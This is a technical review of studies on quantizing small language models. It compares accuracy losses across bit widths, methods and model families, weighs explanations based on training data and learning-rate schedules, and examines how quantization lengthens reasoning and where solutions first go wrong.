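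That six-problem gap is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 9. It also reverses with 3-bit GPTQ, where QwQ solved only one problem fewer and the distilled model five fewer. On the five-benchmark average, QwQ lost 2.18 points and the distilled model 4.77. At 4 bits, QwQ lost slightly more than the distilled model with AWQ (1.57 against 0.82) and less with GPTQ (0.09 against 1.76).

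Compressing more than just the weights gives the claim more support in some settings. When one method stored the cache of earlier activations in 3 bits, QwQ lost 4.43 points and the distilled model lost 2.19. But with 4-bit weights, activations and cache under FlatQuant, which Liu and colleagues recommend for this setting, QwQ lost 0.84 points and the distilled model lost 2.33.

QwQ's resilience to 3-bit GPTQ may also have been luck, since Lotfi and colleagues measured a 6.4-point loss. They did not test the distilled 32B, so their results cannot show how the two models compare.

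In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two small models, the distilled Qwen 1.5B and Qwen3-4B, the second of which they class as trained by reinforcement learning. Rounding the weights to 3 bits with RTN reduced average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 63.6% to 10.4% for the 1.5B model and from 82.9% to 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

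They then tried two kinds of quantization-aware training. Training on worked solutions left the 1.5B model 10.5 points below its BF16 score and Qwen3-4B 21.4 points below. Training each model to match the probabilities of its own BF16 version left them 8.1 and 9.3 points below. Qwen3-4B may therefore be harder to repair with worked solutions. But the two models also differ in size and generation, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for 4-bit weights.

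For someone choosing a 4-bit model, then, these results give no good reason to avoid one trained by reinforcement learning.

### Do harder problems lose more?

Liu and colleagues report that models lose up to four times as much accuracy on harder benchmarks as on easier ones. In their main example, the distilled Qwen 32B lost 4.17 points on AIME-120, 1.40 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. They also split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and found that one quantized 14B model roughly matched its BF16 version overall but lost over 2 points on the hardest level. In both examples, the activations and the cache were also at 4 bits, so neither is a W4A16 result.

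Rounding activations as well as weights adds more errors and hurts different models. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the 7B Qwen model lost 10.4 points on average and the 8B Llama model lost 5.8, although the Qwen model had held up better when only the weights were rounded, to 3 bits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to large constants that the small Qwen models add when computing part of the cache. These constants reach 402 in the 1.5B model and produce extreme outliers in the cache. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations in Qwen3-4B-Thinking varied about 20% more over the first 30 generated tokens when the model reasoned than when it answered without reasoning.

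With only the weights quantized, by AWQ, the three small models changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Bits | AIME-120 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 4 | +1.7 | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 4 | −1.7 | −3.6 | −0.8 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 4 | −5.8 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 3 | −18.3 | −35.6 | −18.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 3 | −15.0 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
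| Distilled Llama 8B | 3 | −19.2 | −10.4 | −4.0 |

At 4 bits, only the Llama model had its largest loss on AIME. The average AWQ losses across all seven models still followed the expected order, at 2.9 points on AIME-120, 1.2 on MATH-500 and 0.7 on GSM8K. However, the AIME average has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is compatible with no difference.

The 3-bit losses on AIME are too large to be due to chance, but percentage points are a poor way to compare benchmarks of different difficulty. The 1.5B model lost more points on MATH-500 than on AIME partly because it had only 21.7 points to lose on AIME. A model that solves nearly everything on an easy benchmark also tends to lose few points, because most of its problems are far from borderline. If quantization lowered the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 18% on every benchmark,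 a score of 50% would fall by 5 points and a score of 94% by only 1.2.

The odds of a correct answer give a fairer comparison. With 3-bit AWQ, the 7B model's odds fell by about half on AIME and by a quarter on GSM8K. The Llama 8B model's odds fell by two thirds on AIME and by 30% on GSM8K. Quantization therefore hurt performance more on AIME than on GSM8K, and by more than the scores' positions on the accuracy scale would explain. MATH-500 fits this pattern less well, because the 7B model's odds fell by half there too.

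Lv and colleagues also used tests that need no written reasoning. With 3-bit GPTQ, the distilled 1.5B model lost 12.8 points on MATH-500 but only 1.0 on Winogrande, where the model picks which of two nouns completes a sentence, and 3.1 on HellaSwag, where it picks the most likely of four continuations of a passage. Guessing scores 50% on Winogrande and 25% on HellaSwag, so a small model's scores have less room to fall on these tests. The mathematics figures match those of Liu and colleagues to the second decimal, and the two papers share five authors, so they are not independent confirmation of the earlier results.

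Harder problems also take longer to answer, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of difficulty from that of length. The two rise together in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), which rounded three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight, with 8-bit activations, and then trained them to imitate their BF16 versions. The trained models recovered 86% of the original performance on short question-answering tests, 56% on GSM8K, 27% on MATH-500 and 16% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Recovery fell as answers got longer in all six combinations of model and bit width.

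### Newer small reasoning models

The distilled models date from early 2025, and there is less evidence on how well their successors tolerate 4-bit weights. Liu and colleagues added Qwen3-8B in an August 2025 revision and kept their conclusion that W4A16 can be lossless. Lv and colleagues, whose experiments include Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, describe 4-bit weights in groups of 128 as near-lossless on reasoning and other tasks.

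Their detailed results are for 3 and 2 bits, where the newer models are far from robust. At 3 bits, Qwen3-0.6B scored 44.5 points higher on MATH-500 with their best training procedure than with GPTQ alone. Much of the other 2026 work on small Qwen3 models also goes below 3 bits or quantizes the activations. A small reasoning model that does well at 4 bits may therefore have little room for further compression. The 1.5B model lost between 7 and 17 points in the two runs when going from 4 bits to 3, several times what it lost when going from 16 bits to 4.

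## Ordinary small models, and why size alone does not explain the loss

Unlike the distilled DeepSeek models, ordinary instruction-tuned models answer directly or after a few lines of working. Researchers mostly test them on short tasks, many multiple-choice. Zhao and colleagues compared four instruction-tuned Llama models, using groups of 128 weights and Wikipedia text for calibration. The table gives their average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, in percent, and the change after quantization, in percentage points.

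| Model | 16-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit | AWQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.68 | −1.21 | −1.41 | −8.18 | −6.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.48 | −1.22 | −0.30 | −10.65 | −4.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40 | −1.29 | −0.91 | −5.94 | −4.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.64 | −0.42 | −0.26 | −1.97 | −1.62 |

The 70B model loses least in every column. But among the three small models, size makes little difference at 4 bits. An average over these seven tests has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so chance could explain most of the gaps between the small models. Perplexity is less noisy and shows the same pattern. With 4-bit GPTQ, the quantization error on C4 was 0.07 for the 1B model, 0.08 for the 3B, 0.07 for the 8B and 0.04 for the 70B.

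The small models do differ at 3 bits, but with GPTQ the 3B model lost more than the 1B. The 3B model's perplexity on C4 nearly doubled with GPTQ, from 16.19 to 30.34, but rose only to 20.80 with AWQ. So 3-bit weights can do much less damage to the 3B model than they did with GPTQ.

### One 1B model, three different losses

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, found far more damage to the same 1B model. They evaluated 12 instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets. They always used the most probable next token, which removes sampling randomness, but each score still comes from a single quantized copy. The next table shows 4-bit results for four Llama models on six tests, including GSM8K. Where there are two GPTQ figures, they come from different programs.

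| Model | Six-test average, 16-bit | GPTQ | AWQ | GSM8K, 16-bit | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.81 | −10.14 | −5.72 | 33.36 | −25.32 | −15.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.45 | −1.81 | −1.69 | 64.52 | −4.32 | −3.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.23 | −1.26, −2.32 | −1.81 | 76.65 | −4.32, −6.67 | −3.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.76 | −0.25, −0.22 | −0.06 | 88.70 | +0.84, +1.06 | +2.13 |

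The average loss drops sharply between 1B and 3B and then stays about the same up to 8B. The 1B model also became much worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit, its score fell from 41.6 to 25.6 with GPTQ and to 31.2 with AWQ.

Four of the six tests also appear in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. On those four, the 1B model lost an average of 8.4 points with GPTQ and 4.4 with AWQ, against 1.2 and 1.4 on the earlier seven-test average. The model and the nominal bit width are the same, so the explanation must lie in the quantization recipe or the testing. Lee and colleagues put several worked examples in most of their prompts, while Zhao and colleagues used none. The calibration settings also differed. Lee and colleagues made their GPTQ copies of the Llama 3.2 models with AutoRound, which chooses the rounding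 in its own way, so those copies may not be typical of GPTQ. The effects of these differences have not been separated.

Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested seven models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with NF4, and the 1B model lost 16.7% of its GSM8K score. In the results of Lee and colleagues, it lost 76% with GPTQ and 46% with AWQ. Knowing only that a 1B model was quantized to 4 bits is therefore not enough to tell whether it lost a sixth of its correct answers or three quarters.

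Lee and colleagues made nine 4-bit versions of Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, and in all nine, scores fell more on GSM8K than on the other five tests. GSM8K is the only one of the six that requires the model to write out a solution instead of choosing among given options. A multiple-choice average therefore probably understates how much accuracy users lose when they ask for worked answers.

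Rahimov's results, given here as percentage changes relative to each model's 16-bit score, point the same way for the smallest models:

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | HellaSwag | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −16.7 | −2.7 | −5.1 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −10.6 | −9.3 | −2.6 | −11.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.1 | −2.7 | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −4.1 | −2.4 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
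| Llama-3.2-3B | −4.0 | −3.1 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.6 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −1.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −4.3 | +1.7 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

On GSM8K, the three models below 2 billion parameters lost 11% to 18% of their original scores, and none of the others lost more than 4.3%. SmolLM2's drop from 49.05% to 40.18% is about 4.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Its drop on ARC-Challenge, from 53.24% to 51.71%, is less than one standard error. Rahimov ran each evaluation once, with one quantization method and one benchmark per ability.

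The abilities that suffered most varied considerably between models. Rahimov ranked six benchmarks by relative loss for each model and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average across pairs of models was 0.29. Ignoring ties, any two benchmarks ranked in the same order for two models about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

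Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade conversations from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight categories. Quantized models' scores fell most in coding and in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), while their reasoning scores rose by about a point. When the researchers read the responses, they found that GPT-4 often marked code down for having fewer examples or comments, and that it had accepted a wrong answer in the reasoning category. The category breakdown covers models of 3, 70 and 405 billion parameters, only one of which is small. The lower coding scores are a reason to test the code that quantized models write, but they don't measure how often that code fails.

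### Two 3B models with very different tolerance

Jang, Yang and Choi, in *Analyzing Quantized Small Language Models for Efficient Edge Deployment*, compared two model families using the same GGUF formats and the same questions. They ran Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory. The abstract mentions 72 quantized variants, but four models in 13 formats make 52, which is the number in the results. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. These are the accuracies on its 1,351 mathematics questions, in percent:

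| Model | 6-bit (q6_K) | Four 4-bit formats | Three 3-bit formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 20.4 to 21.2 | 14.5 to 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6 | 33.5 to 36.0 | 28.6 to 33.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.8 | 31.5 to 35.8 | 19.9 to 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39.7 | 34.0 to 49.1 | 15.5 to 21.6 |

The table has no 16-bit baseline, so it can't show the full loss from 4-bit storage, but it does show that models of similar size can lose very different amounts. Going from 6 bits to 3 lowered the 3B Llama's score by 2 to 7 points and the 3B Qwen's by 18 to 24. At 3 bits, the larger Qwen also scored below the smaller one in two of the three formats and less than two points above it in the third. The evaluation script substituted a random choice whenever it found no answer in a response, but this explains little of the 3B Qwen's drop, because its 3-bit copies gave a recognizable answer to at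 least 88% of the questions, and most of those answers were wrong.

The 3B Qwen's 4-bit Q4_1 copy scored 49.1% in mathematics, over nine points above the 6-bit copy, a gap of about five standard errors. Coarser rounding is unlikely to have made the model better at mathematics. The three 4-bit copies that beat the 6-bit copy also took longer to respond, so they may have written out more working. In engineering, the 6-bit copy beat all four 4-bit copies. A benchmark score depends on how a model answers as well as on what it knows, and quantization can change both.

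### Training text per parameter

The amount of training might explain differences in quantization damage that size does not. Companies often train a family of models on much the same text, so the smaller models get more tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. If the 70B version was trained on the same text, it got only about 230. Comparing models within the family therefore can't show whether the 70B model loses less because it is larger or because it was trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

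Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, argue that training makes a real difference. Their suggested reason is that a model trained on more text compresses more information into its weights, so the same rounding error destroys more. They trained models of 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantized each one with GPTQ. Let *D* be the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits per weight. The average rise in negative log-likelihood fitted

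$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{0.507}}{N^{0.344}}\;e^{-P/0.591}$$

where *C* collects the remaining constants. The increase with training data also appeared when they used AWQ and RTN. For the models with the most tokens per parameter, the rise at low bit widths outweighed the benefit of further training, so that training longer produced a worse quantized model.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar formula by another route. They took Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and quantized these checkpoints at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, up to 206 billion training tokens. Their fit for GPTQ was

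$$\Delta = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.5251}}{N^{0.2261}\,P^{5.4967}}$$

The two formulas imply these changes in quantization error:

| Change | Kumar and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the training tokens | × 1.42 | × 1.44 |
| Twice the parameters, same tokens | × 0.79 | × 0.85 |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens | × 1.46 | × 1.99 |
| 3 bits instead of 4 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |

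Surprisingly, the third row shows that both formulas predict a larger model loses somewhat more when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is held fixed. If the formulas are right, the larger models in a family lose less from quantization only because they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

The formula from Ouyang and colleagues predicts a 4-bit quantization error of about 0.41 for an 8B model trained on 16 trillion tokens, and about 0.25 for a 70B model trained on the same text. For Llama models of these sizes, the errors Zhao and colleagues measured on C4 with GPTQ come to 0.07 and 0.04. The predicted ratio between the two models is close to the measured one, but both predictions are about six times too high. The formula is being extrapolated from 206 billion training tokens to 16 trillion, and from training in one stage to training in several. Kumar and colleagues warn that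 fitted constants like theirs depend heavily on the architecture and the data.

The Qwen results fit the formulas less well. Jang and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens. If both sizes were trained on all of them, the 1.5B model had 12,000 tokens per parameter and the 3B had 6,000, yet the 3B lost more accuracy at 3 bits. This is only a rough counterexample, because the formulas predict log-likelihood rather than accuracy.

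### The learning rate as a rival explanation

More training usually also means a change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The rate typically ends much lower than it began. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over most of the run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and drops it near the end.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that this drop in the learning rate, more than the quantity of text, drives the increase in quantization error. The study covers hundreds of quantized checkpoints from open models, including SmolLM3, a 3B model trained on about 11 trillion tokens. SmolLM3's 4-bit error rose early in training, stayed fairly flat through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and then rose sharply when the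 rate began to fall. If the error had followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, it would have more than tripled with every tenfold increase in tokens, even while the learning rate was constant.

SmolLM3 is a single run, and developers often change the training data in the final phase as well. OLMo 2, another family in the analysis, switched to higher-quality text when its learning rate began its steepest fall. So Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on one source of text. They kept the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and branched off shorter runs at several points by lowering the rate early. All these runs ended with comparable 4-bit error, although the longest used about eight times as many tokens as the shortest. The formula from Kumar and colleagues predicts a nearly threefold difference.

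Each of the earlier experiments confounds the learning rate with the amount of training data, though in a different way. Ouyang and colleagues compared checkpoints within a run, so their later checkpoints had seen more text and also had a lower learning rate. They attribute the later checkpoints' extra fragility to weights barely moving late in training, so that rounding pushes them outside their recent range. But a low learning rate makes weights move less, whatever the model has learned. Kumar and colleagues avoided comparing checkpoints partway through a schedule by training a separate model for each amount of data and letting each one finish its schedule. Under a cosine schedule, however, a longer run also spends more steps at very low learning rates.

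Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated that design with both schedules. With cosine decay, quantization error rose with training data, as before. With warmup-stable-decay, it rose slowly for a 70-million-parameter model and did not rise for a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had tried a linear decay on their 30-million-parameter model and found that the effect persisted. Like cosine decay, linear decay lowers the learning rate throughout most of the run, so it is a weaker test than holding the rate constant. But the amount of text seems to have some effect independent of the schedule in the smallest models, which have the most tokens per parameter.

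When the amount of training text was fixed, higher peak learning rates consistently gave lower quantization error in the 160-million-parameter runs, even between two runs whose unquantized models were about equally good. The same pattern appeared in a 7B model trained on 300 billion tokens. The 7B result is more relevant to the small models people use in practice than the 160-million-parameter runs are.

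### Sharp and flat minima

Both camps suspect the same underlying cause, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If *e* is the list of all rounding errors and *K* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, then near the end of training the loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top K e$$

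For independent errors with variance *s*²/12, the expected rise is (*s*²/24) tr(*K*), so doubling the trace of *K* doubles the damage on the same grid. This expression is also consistent with the two formulas, in which going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by about 5, close to the 4.6-fold rise in squared rounding error.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace during training. It stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell. The quantization error followed a similar pattern. Quantization harmed models trained at lower learning rates more, even though they ended up closer to their quantized copies. The researchers hypothesize that the loss rose so steeply in these models that even smaller rounding errors did more harm, but they did not vary the curvature separately from everything else.

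Lowering the learning rate improves the unquantized model, so developers can't simply skip it. One alternative is to average the weights of several checkpoints. For a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant rate, averaging produced a worse 16-bit model than lowering the rate did, but a better 3-bit model than any of the runs with a lowered rate.

Later training can also change how well a model tolerates quantization without changing its size. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage that followed its main training. Training on long documents made the model more robust, while training on general reasoning made it much more fragile. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on preferences between answers recovered some of the robustness. The released model combines 90% of the final weights with 10% of those from a checkpoint of the reasoning stage,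 and it lost less from quantization than either did alone.

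## How quantization changes a small model's chain of reasoning

A benchmark score measures only whether final answers are right. Quantizing a model to 4 bits can leave its score unchanged but make its solutions longer. When the score drops, it does not show where the reasoning went wrong.

Slightly different probabilities are enough to send a model down another path. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) measure how much the next-token probabilities of the original model, *p*, and of its quantized copy, *q*, overlap:

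$$\text{overlap} = \sum_k \min\big(p(k),\,q(k)\big)$$

The 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would pick the same token 94% to 96% of the time, on average, if their random choices were matched as closely as possible. At 95%, treating tokens as independent, there is about an even chance that the two texts differ within 14 tokens. After that, each model continues from its own text. Two runs of the same 16-bit model also diverge when tokens are drawn at random, so a different solution is not necessarily worse.

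### Longer reasoning in Qwen3-4B

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, recorded both accuracy and length for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. They used groups of 128 weights and six benchmarks: AIME 2025, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, MBPP and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixture of multi-step reasoning tasks. For each benchmark they computed a token inflation ratio,

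$$\text{inflation} = \frac{L_{\text{quantized}} - L_{\text{BF16}}}{L_{\text{BF16}}} \times 100\%$$

where *L* is the average number of reasoning tokens the model writes before its final answer. On BBH, the BF16 model averaged 2,674 tokens and the 4-bit GPTQ version 3,417. The difference is 743 tokens, so the inflation is 743/2,674 = 27.8%. The table averages accuracy and inflation over the six benchmarks.

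| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average inflation | Range across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 72.5 | – | – |
| RTN, 4-bit | 61.2 | +42.5% | +13.5% to +104.6% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 71.6 | +12.0% | +1.6% to +27.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 73.2 | +8.2% | −7.0% to +36.4% |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 70.7 | +6.0% | −2.2% to +19.3% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 67.1 | +48.7% | +14.3% to +106.8% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 45.7 | +276.1% | +34.3% to +957.4% |

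The samples are small, with 100 questions per benchmark and 30 for AIME. The difference between two of these average accuracies has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ at 4 bits are statistically indistinguishable from BF16. RTN's loss of 11.3 points is about four standard errors. Like RTN, HQQ uses no calibration data, so the lack of it cannot by itself explain why RTN did so badly.

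LiveCodeBench, one of the six benchmarks, looks unreliable. The BF16 model solved 15% of its problems and the 3-bit GPTQ version solved 22%, which suggests the score depends on something besides programming ability, perhaps the format of the answer.

The inflation averages also depend heavily on single benchmarks. With 3-bit AWQ, the average MBPP solution grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609, which accounts for more than half of the 276% average inflation. Without MBPP, the average for 4-bit AWQ would fall from 8.2% to 2.6%.

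### When longer answers cancel faster decoding

If a quantized model produces tokens faster by some factor, the time per answer changes by

$$\frac{\text{time}_{\text{quantized}}}{\text{time}_{\text{BF16}}} = \frac{1 + \text{inflation}}{\text{speedup}}$$

Lian and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.2 to 1.4 times for 4-bit weights, so outputs 20% to 40% longer would cancel the gain. GPTQ made outputs on BBH 27.8% longer, which at that speedup would change the running time by between a 9% decrease and a 7% increase. The measured time rose 2.5%, from 285 seconds with the BF16 model to 292 seconds with a 4-bit one.

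But BBH is an unfavourable case for GPTQ. At the average inflation of GPTQ or AWQ, a 4-bit model would still finish 7% to 23% sooner than the BF16 model. RTN's average inflation would cancel the speedup.

Longer answers can cause more delay on a busy server, because each one occupies memory and processing capacity that other requests are waiting for. In a test with the larger Qwen3-30B, making the reasoning 10% longer raised the wait for the first visible token from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds for the slowest tenth of requests.

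The model also produces extra tokens when it uses tools. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, 4-bit GPTQ made Qwen3-4B's reasoning 13.3% longer, while the number of tool calls rose only from 7.56 to 7.85 and accuracy fell from 52.1% to 50.9%.

### Do the measurements of length conflict?

Liu and colleagues came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their tests of the distilled DeepSeek models, the answers of 4-bit versions closely matched the BF16 answers in length, and only more aggressive quantization made them longer. Lotfi and colleagues later published answer lengths for several of the same models. Converted to the inflation ratio and averaged over five benchmarks, their 4-bit results can stand beside the others:

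| Study | Model | Temperature | Length limit (tokens) | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Distilled models, 1.5B and up | 0.6 | 32,768 | – | about 0 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.6 | above 38,000 | +18% | +21% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.6 | above 38,000 | +11% | +4% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Distilled Llama 8B | 0.6 | above 38,000 | +1% | +3% |
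| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0 | above 61,000 | +12% | +8% |

The last two limits are inferred from the longest average answers in each study, which at 3 bits reached 38,793 and 61,590 tokens.

The token limit matters because a few runaway answers can greatly raise the average length. On GSM8K, 4-bit AWQ lengthened the 1.5B model's average answer by 1,068 tokens, yet accuracy hardly changed (84.2% to 83.5%). If 2% of the answers had run on for an extra 50,000 tokens, they would account for nearly all of that increase. A limit of 32,768 tokens would have cut those answers short and made the measured increase smaller.

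Decoding differs too. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so once it starts to repeat a passage, no random choice can break the loop. Helcig and colleagues give 0.7 as the recommended temperature for Qwen3. Some of the inflation in Qwen3-4B may therefore come from a setting its developers advise against.

Helcig and colleagues also made the most precise measurement at 4 bits. They ran Qwen3-8B three times on all 1,319 GSM8K problems at temperature 0.6. Its reasoning averaged 2,051 tokens in BF16 and 2,111 at 4 bits. That 3% increase is far too consistent across problems to be chance, although the length on a single problem varied by about 19% from run to run. With that much variation, a single run on 100 problems would measure the increase with an error of about 3 percentage points, as large as the increase itself. The limit of 8,192 tokens cut off 54 of the 3,957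 answers from the 4-bit model and 40 from the BF16 model, so the true increase is probably a little larger.

The studies agree that 3-bit weights make small models write more. At 4 bits, they disagree substantially only about the distilled 1.5B model. For models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, GPTQ and AWQ seem to add 0 to 12% to the length of the output, a difference that could easily be missed on a bar chart.

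Lian and colleagues report that quantization lengthened Qwen3-30B's reasoning more on problems the BF16 model had solved, and sometimes shortened it on problems the BF16 model had failed. They take this as a sign that the quantized model needs extra steps to reach the same answer. But wrong answers tend to be long (in Qwen3-8B, about 2.4 times as long as right ones), so selecting the problems that BF16 failed also selects those where its reasoning happened to run long. A second BF16 run would probably be shorter on those problems too. Helcig and colleagues avoided this bias by keeping only problems that both versions solved in all three runs, and still found a 3% increase in length.

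### Hesitation and abandoned answers

Some of the extra text is second-guessing. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the distilled 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500, after tuning its instructions until it agreed with human labels over 95% of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the correct solution in its reasoning but did not give it as the final answer. The BF16 model made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. With 3-bit AWQ, it made 265 errors, 139 of them from overthinking. With 3-bit GPTQ, overthinking errors rose only to 39.

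In one example, the task was to give the largest eight-digit binary number in decimal. The 3-bit model correctly computed 255, but its reasoning then turned to whether "eight-digit" meant something else, and it never finished.

To see which tokens quantization affects most, they gave both models the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

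$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The tokens with the highest average divergence included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Digits and mathematical symbols had the lowest. Divergence was also much higher wherever the BF16 model was already unsure of the next token.

Much of this happens because the same shift in log-odds changes a close choice more than a near-certain one. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and quantization shifts their log-odds by 0.2. A probability of 50% becomes 55%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.2%, and the divergence is about 25 times larger in the first case. Digits in the middle of a calculation are usually near-certain, while the choice between continuing and reconsidering is often close. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that any other small disturbance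 of the weights should have a similar effect.

They then lowered the scores of 50 hesitation words by a fixed amount at every step. Averaged over six quantized versions of the 1.5B model, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23%, depending on the strength of the penalty, without reducing accuracy. The best penalty for the 4-bit GPTQ version raised its average accuracy from 45.2% to 48.4%. That gain is probably inflated, because they chose the best of eight strengths using the same benchmarks. The penalty also raised the BF16 model's accuracy by 2.1 points, so it does not specifically undo the effects of quantization.

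### Finding the first faulty step

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, looked for the step at which a quantized model's solution first goes wrong. They studied ordinary instruction-tuned models, which write short numbered solutions. They quantized the models to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ. They also tested SmoothQuant, which stores weights and activations in 8 bits, and found almost no accuracy loss on GSM8K or MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes. The table gives the 16-bit accuracy in percent and the change at 4 bits in percentage points.

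| Model | GSM8K, 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ | MATH, 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.56 | −6.44 | −5.98 | 20.58 | −4.38 | −4.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.26 | −2.81 | −5.69 | 45.82 | −5.06 | −3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.98 | −0.45 | −1.13 | 50.72 | −4.28 | −4.68 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.37 | −16.30 | −16.76 | 23.98 | −15.96 | −16.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.23 | −7.12 | −8.34 | 43.74 | −18.14 | −12.54 |
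| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.35 | −1.67 | −1.59 | 63.30 | −7.30 | −8.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.04 | −0.54 | −1.90 | 72.48 | −2.64 | −2.88 |

The abstract's "drops up to 69.81%" refers to the smallest Qwen model, whose MATH score fell from 23.98% to 7.24% with GPTQ. The paper also reports losses of 100% on AIME, but these models could solve very few AIME problems before quantization. For the 1B Llama model, the 100% loss was three problems out of 90.

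To find the first error in the quantized model's reasoning, Li and colleagues collected problems that the 16-bit model solved and the quantized one failed. They gave five large models, including DeepSeek-R1, each problem with its correct answer and both solutions. Each model labeled the first faulty step and the type of error, and gave a reason. The researchers kept DeepSeek-R1's label if at least three of the other four models gave the same one. Otherwise, two human annotators decided. The automatic labels matched the final human judgment in 97.2% of 9,908 cases.

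The labels fall into four groups:

- Conceptual errors misunderstand the problem or overlook one of its conditions.
- Method errors use an unsuitable procedure or misapply a formula.
- Execution errors are slips in arithmetic or algebra.
- Reasoning errors draw a conclusion that does not follow from the earlier steps.

In one execution error, a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value of *c* for which the circle *x*² − 10*x* + *y*² + 6*y* + *c* = 0 has radius 1. It completed the squares correctly, which gives a squared radius of 34 − *c*, but then set *c* − 34 equal to 1 and answered 35 instead of 33. Li and colleagues say that first errors tend to come early and spoil the steps that follow, although this one came in the eighth of nine steps.

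They conclude that quantization mainly adds method and execution errors. Their counts for all seven models support a weaker claim:

| First error | 16-bit models, all failures | 4-bit models, new failures |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 61% | 62% |
| Method | 12% | 16% |
| Execution | 12% | 20% |
| Reasoning | 12% | 1% |

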